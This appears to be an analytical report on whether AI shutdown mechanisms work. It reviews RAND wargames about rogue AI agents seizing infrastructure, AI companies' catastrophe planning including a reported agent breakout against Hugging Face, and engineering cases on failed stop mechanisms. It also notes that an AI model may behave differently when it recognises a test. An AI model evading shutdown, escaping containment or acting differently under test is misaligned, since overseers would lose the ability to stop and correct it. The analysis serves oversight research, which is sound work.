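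RAND has published other sets of games from the same series, and they are easy to confuse because the reports all have *Infinite Potential* in their titles. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four games about rogue AI agents. The report on "societal warfare" covers seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI. The report on economic and social effects covers 26 games about lost jobs and powerful AI companies, and another report covers European games.

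| Scenarios | Games | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Games in Europe or with European scenarios | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |

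Adding these numbers would probably overstate the total, because Business and Civil Society appears in both sets of 26, and the European games overlap with the first set in date and apparently in subject.

The Robot Insurgency games are the most directly relevant to shutdown. Smith and colleagues had players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the President, while a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each game lasted two hours and required no preparation.

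In the first turn, a cyberattack hits driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

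The four groups had 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth game came from government, including three current or former principals, whereas the third game had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. A junior analyst playing the Secretary of Defense can raise a good question about shutting down a power station, but her decision is weak evidence of what a real Secretary would decide.

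A note-taker recorded the issues on which decisions depended in each discussion, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans or "playbooks" they thought the government needed. RAND analysts then compared the notes from the four games. They included both what players asked for and what the discussion implied they needed. This is a reasonable way to gather ideas about an emergency that has not happened. But analysts who look for missing capabilities will nearly always find some, and the report does not rank them by cost or by how much difference they would make.

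### Who did it, and who can order a stop?

Players in all four Robot Insurgency games spent much of the first turn trying to work out who had launched the attack, and their answer determined almost everything else. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for Chinese military action elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks. It would have been hard to do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

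RAND told players about the attack in the first turn and revealed its cause in the second, so the game did not test whether the government could detect a rogue AI. Players did note that detection might be slow, because the government has little direct view of what an AI system is doing and would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. In the Societal Warfare games, RAND found that players struggled to agree on who was responsible in time to respond usefully, even though they only had to discuss the evidence they were given.

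The government's authority was a problem mainly because it did not own the machines. Players wanted to shut down infected robots and vehicles but were unsure how to coordinate with the companies that had made and deployed them, some of which might be abroad. In two games, players discussed requiring shutdown switches in many kinds of product, but worried about the effects on security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government disable a dangerous vehicle could also let the government or a hacker disable someone's car for a bad reason.

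Smith and colleagues put players on a ready-made committee advising the President, so the players never had to work out who should be involved. In the Societal Warfare games, RAND looked at less orderly situations, where state and local officials might face an attack first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. RAND recommends naming a clear lead for any campaign that crosses jurisdictions. HHS made a similar recommendation after Crimson Contagion.

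A related problem is when to treat an AI failure as an emergency. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. They recommend that AI developers set out escalation procedures and hold regular training exercises on them. Their RAND report is a study of preparedness, not the record of a game, so it gives the players' worries some independent support. It dates from July 2025, and companies have had reasons to revise their rules since then.

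### How would they communicate, and what would they switch off?

In the second turn of every Robot Insurgency game, players proposed responses that depended on contacting companies, foreign governments and the public. Players in only one of the four games pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications network, and they asked for a secure way to communicate without it.

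This is a good finding, and it is a little alarming that only one of the games produced it. That suggests a tabletop's findings depend heavily on who attends. If one group in four would notice a given problem, a single exercise has a 75% chance of missing it. Four independent exercises would all miss it with probability 0.75⁴, or about 32%, and it would take nine to bring the chance below 10%. The one-in-four figure is only a rough guess from a handful of groups, but it supports running cheap tabletops repeatedly with different people.

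Players disagreed more about what to tell the public. In the two games that covered this, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines as a form of civil defence. Others replied that people could destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. They agreed only that the government should have a plan for its public messages. Players in all four games also wanted officials to have a private channel to China set up before the emergency.

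The players were most pessimistic about the means of stopping the agents. In every game, they questioned whether the United States could shut down the affected systems on a wide scale. They wanted to be able to shut down only the riskiest systems but did not know which those were. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug. Without one, they used the government's general list of critical sectors, which includes most of what a modern country needs to function.

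Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because a rogue agent controlling a robot's software might disable a switch in that software. Others wanted manual backups. Players' ideas for attacking the agents ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Without a tested option between those two, an adviser would struggle to advise a President well.

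Nobody tried any of these methods. RAND also wrote both turns in advance, so the agents were still spreading in the second turn whatever the players had recommended in the first. This prompted a useful discussion of what to do next, but because the designers had in effect decided that any early containment would fail, that failure isn't evidence about whether a stop mechanism would work.

The same limit applies to the 26 games played from June 2025. Players crafted responses to a crisis, and none of the games was a live test of a stop mechanism. The games can show whether a dozen people can think of a response in two hours, and what they find missing when they try. Girven, a RAND researcher who has worked on the series, claims too much in writing that it tests whether society can maintain control as the interaction between people and machines speeds up.

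The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a smaller crisis simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants played bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, then saw signs of foreign interference. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes an attendee, Peter Huang, as saying that there is "no plan, no manual" for any of this. He may well have been right about what the participants could use that day, but one attendee's remark cannot rule out a classified government plan or a procedure inside a company.

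### What AI companies are rehearsing

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophe. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) reprints the report, which is mainly about politics. The executives expect a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. The cause might be a person misusing an available model, or a swarm of AI agents breaking out of a company's test environment, as OpenAI's agents did that July when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

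The planners are preparing for public anger and for a Congress that tries to shut down AI quickly, and they focus mostly on how they would educate its members. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, the companies do not expect new regulation to pass at present but want to influence what lawmakers consider after a disaster. This preparation is reasonable, and an informed Congress would probably write better rules than a panicked one. But the plans all concern what happens after somebody should have stopped the agents.

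An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company holds preparedness exercises "where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios". The spokesperson added that OpenAI does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment, as Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* also notes. OpenAI's description fits a tabletop exercise, but it omits who takes part, how often the exercises are held, whether participants write after-action reports, and whether an engineer ever stops a running system during one.

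The companies may practise shutdowns without saying so publicly. Axios was asking about political fallout, and a company with a well-rehearsed stop procedure might not want to describe it to potential attackers. The public has no basis for judging either way. The companies could disclose a good deal without helping an attacker, such as the date of the last live test and whether it met its time limit.

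Axios mentions a shutdown mechanism, but only as a proposed law. Some members of both parties and some people in the industry support requiring a "kill switch" on advanced AI, while experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A company might still be able to stop its own agents, so this doubt is no reason to skip testing whether it can.

Other outlets have repeated the Axios report but made it sound more dramatic. Axios described a hacker who allegedly used AI tools in a campaign against South Korean financial organisations, including two banks. Digital Trends attributed the campaign to "rogue AI agents". Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* puts runaway AI at the centre of the planning, although Axios gives human misuse as an equally possible cause. These articles all rely on the same reporting, much of it from unnamed insiders,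 so they count as one piece of evidence about what the companies are doing.

### Judgements without a comparison group

Most findings from these exercises are participants' judgements. None of the organisers compared trained and untrained groups in a later emergency, a weakness that also limits reviews of health exercises. Participants had also usually chosen to come, and RAND invited many of its players because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it. Such people may well overestimate how much the country needs new AI capabilities.

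Repeating a game does not remove this bias. Players in all four Robot Insurgency games asked for a better way to shut down robots, but they were all responding to the same story, in which robots had just killed people. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between games to sharpen the discussion. The groups' agreement is good evidence that the story leads players to ask how to shut down robots, but weaker evidence that this question will matter in a real emergency.

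Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might receive a capability that the first four groups lacked, such as fast identification of the attacker. RAND could fairly easily test whether the capability changes players' decisions by randomly assigning groups to play with or without it. This would help a government choose what to invest in, but it would not show that the capability could be built or would work, because the organisers would announce its results themselves.

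Defenders of tabletops reasonably argue that many of the most useful findings don't need a control group, because they are not claims about cause and effect. Suppose a company's head of security and its chief technology officer each say that only the other can order the AI agents to stop. The company can read its own policy, find that no one is named in it, and correct it that afternoon, without comparing itself with similar companies. It would need a control group only to show that holding the exercise made its later response faster or safer.

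The reply is strongest when participants hold the jobs they are playing. In Cyber Storm, staff mostly played themselves, so a lawyer who did not know who could approve a message had exposed a gap in her own organisation. A RAND analyst playing a cabinet member may not know about an existing plan, so her confusion is only a reason to ask the department whether it has one. Checking either finding takes far less work than running the exercise.

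A claim about the stop mechanism is harder to check. If the same company's engineer says the agents would stop within ten minutes, reading the policy will not show whether that is true.

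## What do live tests and real emergencies reveal about stop mechanisms?

Engineers can find out whether a stop mechanism works by triggering it in a planned test or, if they never do that, when an emergency happens. Four well-documented cases include examples of both. At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, the circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor stayed closed. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted the main database by mistake, and colleagues found that the backups they looked for were missing. Google deliberately breaks parts of its systems every year to see what happens. Facebook accidentally disconnected its data centres in 2021.

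Only Salem involves a stop mechanism in the strict sense. But backups and emergency logins are like stop mechanisms in that people rely on them without using them day to day, and so have few chances to notice when one has stopped working.

### The breakers at Salem

Electric power holds up the control rods of the two reactors at Salem, in New Jersey. The power runs through two circuit breakers in a row, so if either one opens, the rods fall into the core and the reactor shuts down, which engineers call a trip. In 1983 each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment released a mechanical latch when it lost power, and the shunt trip opened the breaker when it received a current. *Bulletin 83-01*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a weakness in this kind of design. An automatic order to trip went only to the undervoltage attachment, while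 an operator's order went to both devices.

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 was starting up, at 20% power, when it lost an electrical supply and the water level in its steam generators fell rapidly. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, an operator tripped the reactor by hand because of the falling water level, and it stopped. The plant's staff investigated the manual trip and the events around it but missed the breaker failure.

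Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers failed again. The operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis of the two events, or about 30 seconds, according to the bulletin. The company discovered the earlier failure only after NRC inspectors arrived the next day and asked questions, which led it to reread the computer's printout for 22 February.

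Both events were real demands for a shutdown. The breakers failed, but the operators tripped the reactor by hand. Given that the breakers had failed, the NRC estimated the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each event, or roughly one in 430. The estimate assumes a 10% chance that the operators would not have tripped the reactor by hand.

*Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) told the NRC's commissioners that the latches in the undervoltage attachments had most likely stuck. Inspectors suspected a combination of dust, wear, lack of lubrication, and corrosion from improper lubrication that January. A worn attachment might also have pushed too weakly. Westinghouse, the manufacturer, expected the bar that opens a breaker to need at most 31 ounces of force, but one of the six breakers that consultants measured at Salem needed 38. Westinghouse had set no minimum force for the attachment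 to deliver.

The company had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since installation. Its work orders for the January repairs classified them as unrelated to safety.

A tabletop discussion could not have predicted that both latches would stick on 22 February, but it could have turned up good reasons to worry. NRC's *Issue 75* points out that the failures closely resembled problems the regulator had already described to plants in two bulletins and a circular. A maintenance manager asked when the breakers were last serviced would have had no good answer. Someone who knew the wiring could also have asked why the automatic signal reached only one of the two devices.

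### What Salem's tests had missed

At Salem, the company opened one of a reactor's two breakers through the undervoltage attachment each month, so each breaker was tested this way every two months. It also opened the breakers every week through the shunt trip. Seeing the breakers open in these weekly tests gave staff no evidence about the undervoltage attachment, the only device that an automatic shutdown order would use.

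The trials may even have done harm. Dircks's list of possible causes includes more frequent operation than the designers intended and nicks in the latch from the vibration of repeated openings. The NRC later had the company test the shunt trip monthly instead.

The earlier warnings came from both tests and real demands:

| Date | Reactor | Type of event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1982 | Unit 2 | Planned test | One breaker failed to open |
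| 6 January 1983 | Unit 2 | Real demand | One breaker failed to open |
| 20 February 1983 | Unit 1 | Real demand | Both breakers opened |
| 22 February 1983 | Unit 1 | Real demand | Both breakers failed to open |
| 25 February 1983 | Unit 1 | Real demand | Both breakers failed to open |

The August test found a faulty breaker. The company replaced a coil, tested the breaker and returned it to service. After the January failure, it cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Unit 1's breakers too, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. Those breakers worked correctly on 20 February but failed two days later. The company had treated each failure as a fault in one breaker, but all the breakers were ageing.

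The fault was also hard to reproduce. After 25 February, staff lubricated all but one of the failed attachments, and the lubricated ones then worked every time. The remaining one was damaged before anyone could inspect it. The NRC later planned to instruct its regional offices on preserving evidence after an incident.

Before Salem could restart, the NRC wanted much stricter tests. Westinghouse had to operate each new attachment 25 times. The company then had to fit it to a breaker, operate it ten more times at half-hour intervals, and time the breaker's response to a signal from the protection system. An earlier version of the company's programme allowed for 40 or 50 trips if an attachment failed during the first ten. The NRC's consultants objected that even one failure put the device in doubt, however many successes followed. The NRC agreed and told the company not to install any attachment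 that failed.

Once the plant was running, the company had to test both opening devices on the main breakers every month and time the breakers. A breaker that opens more slowly than it did last month may be about to stick. The company also had to test the undervoltage attachment before any startup unless it had done so within the past week. If a test found a fault, the company had to tell the NRC before repairing it, which would make it harder to fix one breaker quietly and carry on.

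That July, the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) extended the lessons to every American reactor. "ATWS" stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. Plants had to analyse every unplanned shutdown and keep enough data to check whether their safety equipment had worked. They also had to test equipment after maintenance and test the trip system during operation, testing each way of opening the breakers separately. Owners of Westinghouse reactors had to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt trip, the device that had shut down the Salem reactor both times.

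At a June 1983 meeting on these proposals, a reviewer, W. Kerr, asked how well the remedy matched the problem. According to the NRC minutes, he said the task force had blamed poor maintenance and management, then proposed more equipment. He had a good point, since a careless crew can neglect two devices as easily as one. But a latch and an electric coil are unlikely to fail for the same reason in the same week, so a second device leaves time to notice that the first has failed. The separate tests matter because a working shunt trip would otherwise hide a stuck latch.

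In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1992), the NRC dropped two of its requirements for plants: testing how long breakers last and replacing them periodically.

### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss their code. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), its engineers spent the evening of January 31 trying to repair a standby copy of the main database, which had fallen behind during a surge in traffic. At about 23:30, one of them tried to empty the standby's data directory but started deleting the main database's directory by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

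GitLab had four procedures that might have helped:

- A scheduled job made a backup every 24 hours and uploaded it to online storage. The storage was empty, because the backup program was an older version that could not read the current database.
- The cloud provider could take snapshots of whole disks. GitLab had not switched this on for the database servers, because it assumed its other backups were enough.
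- The standby server held a live copy of the database. Engineers had already wiped it as part of the repair.
- Another kind of snapshot copied the database to a test environment once a day. This was working, but GitLab had never meant it for disaster recovery.

GitLab recovered using the test-environment snapshot. The last scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer had happened to make another by hand about six hours before the accident. Copying it back took around 18 hours because the test environment ran on cheap, slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

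The backup job sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the required authentication. The engineers saw no alerts and had no reason to think anything was wrong.

This was a real demand, and a tabletop beforehand might have left people overconfident. A manager could have said in good faith that GitLab had several ways to recover its data, and the facilitator would probably have moved on. Asking who had last restored the database from a backup would have been more useful. GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the procedure regularly because nobody was responsible for it, and managers at a tabletop could have discovered that quickly.

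Nobody knew about the clash of software versions or the rejected emails, so a discussion could not have found them. An engineer could have found them without a large-scale live test, starting by opening the storage folder and seeing that it was empty. But to learn that recovery would take 18 hours, somebody would have had to restore a full copy, or at least time part of one. GitLab's plans afterwards included testing backup restores automatically, monitoring the backup job and naming an owner for the safety of its data.

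### Google's planned disasters

Google engineers founded the Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Every year they spend several days deliberately causing real failures in the company's systems, and *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes what they found. They also bar key experts and leaders from helping, to see whether everyone else can cope.

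Google began with small tests that caused no disruption, some of which were not very useful. Later it shut down the main servers that store its source code, and discovered that several critical functions depended on them and had no copy elsewhere. After fixing those, it simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, and took down a real data centre as part of the test.

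Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their office workstations. Those services failed because the organisers also disconnected the Mountain View campus, reasoning that an earthquake would very likely hit it as well. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the cafeterias.

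Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency shifts. To send them the alerts, someone had to change a setting in a system that the "earthquake" had affected. The system for approving internal requests kept working, but everyone who could approve them was in Mountain View, and only they could name substitutes.

Google also tested its emergency communications plan. The first time, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and the company learned that the line could hold only 40. In another test, a data centre had to run on its generators for so long that it needed a large amount of diesel. The staff could not find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

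These were planned tests, and a careful discussion could have found some of the faults. A list of approvers with their office addresses would have exposed the approval problem, and whoever ran the conference line may have known its limit. But the login failure surprised many of the people involved, and a tabletop participant who knew the communications plan existed would probably have assumed that colleagues could find it.

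Before each test at Google, experts from several teams review it, and the organisers must have a plan for undoing it. They can try a new test in a sandbox (a copy set apart from the live system), but the copy may have different settings and give a less realistic result. If a team already knows that its service would not survive, Google counts the service as having failed and leaves it out of the test, but no team can claim a pass in advance. During the tests, technical staff in a command centre watch everything under way. If a test goes wrong, they reverse it or repair the damage.

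Even with these precautions, the tests have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue. They also take up the time of hundreds of staff. Krishnan thinks the tests are worthwhile and reports that the company resolved most scenarios in the latest round "painlessly". This is an insider's account, and it doesn't give figures for how many tests each service failed or whether real outages became rarer. Its reports of individual faults are more convincing than its overall verdict, because they required Google to reveal some embarrassing details.

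### The outage Facebook had not rehearsed

Facebook's backbone is the private network that connects its data centres. On 4 October 2021, staff doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure the backbone's spare capacity, and the command disconnected the entire network. Facebook (2021) explained in an engineering post the next day that it had an audit tool, a kind of stop mechanism, that was supposed to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept the tool from working.

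A second safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers tell the rest of the internet where to find its services. Each one withdraws from the internet if it cannot reach a data centre, because that usually means its own connection is bad. When the backbone went down, they all withdrew at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook, although the name servers were still running.

The engineers could not log in to repair the damage because the normal network and the separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies were both down. Many of their diagnostic tools relied on the same name servers. The company had to send people to the data centres, where strong physical security delayed them and the equipment was hard to modify even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's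 parent company (Richard, 2022).

Restoring the services was risky too. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and engineers used that experience to bring the load back gradually without another major failure. But the company had never run a storm that simulated losing the whole backbone.

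Facebook credits the drills with giving its engineers confidence and experience. This is plausible, though nobody can say how the engineers would have done without them. The drills had covered restarting services, which went well, but not regaining access to them, which went badly. That is consistent with the drills having helped, but restarting services may also have been easier than regaining access.

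The outage was a real emergency, but a discussion might have exposed the access problem better than a live test. Facebook could not safely have disconnected its whole backbone as an experiment. A facilitator could have told the engineers that the backbone was down everywhere and asked how they would log in. This would have worked only if someone present understood why the emergency network would fail too, and the company does not explain why it did. Communications of the ACM asked Facebook for more about the audit tool, but a spokesperson declined to add to the post.

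The discussion would not have revealed the bug. To find it, someone would have had to give the audit tool a forbidden command on a copy of the network and check whether the tool rejected the command.

### Do stop mechanisms fail more often in earnest than in tests?

These cases became well known largely because something went wrong, so they can't show how often stop mechanisms fail. A better comparison would record every planned test and every real demand for many identical devices. Emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants would suit this well, because operators start them regularly in tests and occasionally need them when the plant loses outside power.

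The comparison at Salem is much cruder. During the real demands listed in the table, at least eight orders went to individual breakers, and five failed. If the company kept to its schedule at both reactors, it would have tested about a dozen undervoltage attachments between August and February, and the table shows one failure. This looks like a failure rate of more than 60% in real demands and about 8% in tests.

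Neither percentage is very reliable. NRC staff were investigating failures, so they had little reason to list every uneventful trip. Four of the five failures in real demands came from the same pair of breakers within three days, so it would be fairer to count them as one fault. Dircks's judgement that the periodic tests appeared "ineffective" at detecting this type of failure is more useful, because it rests on the breakers' history and doesn't need a precise ratio.

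Mechanisms could perform better or worse in tests than in emergencies. A test can make a mechanism look more reliable than it is if staff prepare for it, or if they trigger only part of the chain, as with the weekly shunt trips. But tests can also reveal failures that people overlook in an emergency, when they are busy and something else may stop the system. Without the second Salem failure, the company might have gone on believing that its breakers had worked on 22 February.

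Repeated tests are most valuable against faults that develop silently and then stay put. Suppose a part breaks without warning at an average rate of λ times a year, and engineers test it every *T* years and repair it at once if it has failed. At a random moment between tests, the chance that it is broken is:

P(broken) = 1 − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*)

If the part breaks on average once every two years (λ = 0.5), the chance of finding it broken in an emergency is about 21% with yearly tests and about 2% with monthly tests. GitLab did not test its backup procedure regularly, so the chance that it was broken could only grow.

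The formula assumes that a test always finds the fault and causes no wear, but neither was true at Salem. A latch that sticks on some days can pass a test on others, so testing it more often helps less than the formula predicts.

### The faults that recur

Salem's latches wore out and GitLab's backups failed while the reactor and the website ran normally. A company notices quickly when its web server breaks because customers complain, but a broken backup prompts no complaints. The ventilators in the American stockpile also became unusable unnoticed. An AI company's script for revoking its agents' credentials could fail unnoticed too, for example after someone renames the service it contacts.

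Several safeguards offer less protection if they depend on the same thing. The risk model in NRC's analysis of Salem gives one breaker a 0.0015 chance of failing and the other a 0.19 chance of failing if the first has, so the chance of both failing is about 0.00028. If the breakers failed independently, it would be 0.0015², or about 0.000002. Shared causes such as poor maintenance therefore make a double failure more than 100 times as likely. Google's teams had the same problem when they chose backup workstations in the same earthquake zone. If an AI company can stop its agents from either of two control panels but both use the same login system, a login failure could disable both.

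People also lost access to the controls when they needed them. Facebook's engineers needed the failed network to repair it, and the security that kept intruders out of the data centres slowed down the repair crew. The company still thought the security was worth the delay, because attacks are a daily concern and such outages should be rare. The balance may be different for an AI company whose agents are the intruders, because it needs controls that its staff can reach quickly and its agents can't reach.

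None of the four cases includes a system that kept running after people thought they had stopped it. Salem came closest on 22 February. The staff could confirm that the reactor had stopped, but they did not check what had stopped it, and they restarted it with both breakers still faulty. An AI company could make the same mistake if its automatic monitor failed to cut off the agents and an engineer happened to do it by hand three seconds later, because a graph of active agents would look almost the same as if the monitor had worked.

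## What can a live shutdown test miss, and what can it damage?

A successful live test is better evidence about a stop mechanism than a successful discussion, but people can easily read too much into a few successes. Live tests can also do damage, and one destroyed a nuclear reactor.

### How much does a pass prove?

Suppose a stop mechanism fails with the same probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* passes and no failures, a company can ask how large *p* would have to be for such a run to have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives what statisticians call the 95% upper bound:

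*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests passed, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure probability | Time needed at one test a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 month |
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 25 years |

A single pass rules out very little, because even a mechanism that fails 19 times in 20 has a 5% chance of passing one test. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A mechanism that has passed ten tests may fail only once in a thousand uses, and engineers who have read its code may have good reasons to think so, but the ten passes don't establish it. A tabletop exercise that stipulates a successful stop doesn't increase *n*.

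The calculation also overstates what 59 passes show, because its two assumptions rarely hold. If the company with 4,000 AI agents runs its shutdown script 59 times in one afternoon, with the same engineer and network settings, it has mostly repeated one test. If someone changes a firewall rule the next day and the script can no longer reach the agents, those passes are irrelevant. Monthly tests would cover more varied conditions, but 59 of them would take about five years. By then the company would probably have replaced much of its software, so the early passes would be for a system that no longer exists.

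Stopping many agents at once doesn't count as many tests of the mechanism either, although it helps find exceptions. In the imagined live test, the database's hourly login check left 40 of the 4,000 agents running. A test on 30 randomly chosen agents would have a 74% chance of missing all 40, while a test on 299 would have less than a 5% chance of missing them. But if the engineers chose all 299 from a department that never uses the database, they would always miss the fault.

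### What a pass leaves open

Companies usually announce live tests in advance, so engineers can repair the shutdown script the day before and managers can put extra people on duty. An unannounced test would be more informative, but staff who see thousands of agents disappear may reasonably think the company is under attack.

In a scheduled test, people also don't have to decide whether the danger is real. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a 'kill switch'*, OpenAI has told members of Congress that after a severe automated warning about its models, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a test begins with the order to stop, the measured stopping time leaves out that decision, which can take up to 30 minutes and may be the hardest part for a tired engineer in the middle of the night.

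Tests often cover only part of what has to stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation checks that an agent has lost its access and stopped all activity. The article says these drills should involve agents working as a team, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models. An operator who has only tested killing the agents' processes still doesn't know whether those controls work.

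A pass also goes out of date when the system changes. The company might give its agents a new payment tool the following week, with a credential that the script doesn't cover. Rerunning the test after each change would help, but some companies change their software many times a day.

An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Finally, a planned test leaves out disputes over the order to stop, which may be its largest omission. Oren Perez's 2026 paper *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable way to stop the system in roughly 80% of them, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. Perez judged that the missing element was legal, not technical, in four out of five of those cases, or about 64% of all the incidents. Reported incidents are not a random sample, and someone else might classify the missing elements differently. Even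 if the true share is half as large, a company could pass every technical test and be unprepared for a common kind of failure.

### Emergencies that nobody can stage

Discussion and simulation have a clear advantage over live tests when the emergency is too dangerous or too large to reproduce. NATO can't start a war to test how its members would respond, so it uses simulations. In its STEADFAST DUEL 2026 exercise, about 8,000 participants from all 32 member countries rehearsed collective defence in a simulated war, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*.

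Legal conflict is also hard to test live, because a government would have to issue a real order against a real company. In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't separate foreign nationals from American users, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary. A tabletop facilitator could have presented such an order to a company's lawyers and engineers a year earlier. The lawyers would have asked whom it covered, and the engineers would have said they couldn't identify those users.

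A nationwide AI outage is a third case where a live test would cause the harm its organisers want to study. Gary Barlet, an executive at the security company Illumio, warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt businesses' workflows overnight. Another executive quoted there, Darren Guccione, thinks smaller companies would suffer most because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both work for companies that sell security products, but their concern is plausible. A government could explore it in a tabletop with hospitals, banks and small firms before requiring anyone to build a national stop mechanism, though the tabletop could not test the participants' forecasts of the damage.

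### The test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a safety test destroyed reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. The plant had diesel generators in case it lost its electricity supply, but they took time to start. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine could power the water pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. Earlier tests had given unsatisfactory results, according to an account in Nuclear Engineering International by Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who had his own reputation to defend.

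The staff were not testing the shutdown system. They were relying on it in case something went wrong.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, revises their 1986 report, which relied on a Soviet account that blamed the operators almost entirely. The 1992 report puts more emphasis on the reactor's design, though its criticism of the staff is still severe.

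The plan specified a thermal power of 700 megawatts. Shortly after midnight, while operators were switching from one control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts for reasons that remain unclear. By 01:03 they had stabilised it at about 200 megawatts and decided to run the test at that level, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*.

By then, xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction, had built up in the reactor core, and the operators had pulled out almost all the control rods. Later calculations put the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight rods, but the operating procedures required at least 15. The IAEA advisers think the operators probably didn't know this. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk, took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result and had become unreliable during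 the test.

The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight cooling pumps slowed with the turbine, so less water flowed through the core and more of it turned to steam. In this reactor, under these conditions, more steam increased the power, which made more steam. At 01:23:40 the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Alarms for a runaway rise in power came on three seconds later.

The shutdown system probably made the surge worse. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, the channel held 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rods started down, the graphite pushed this water out, and because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the power rose at the bottom of the core. The absorbing part had not yet reached that area, because the rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

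Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The advisers think that the extra steam contributed and that the rods were "probably a decisive contributory factor".

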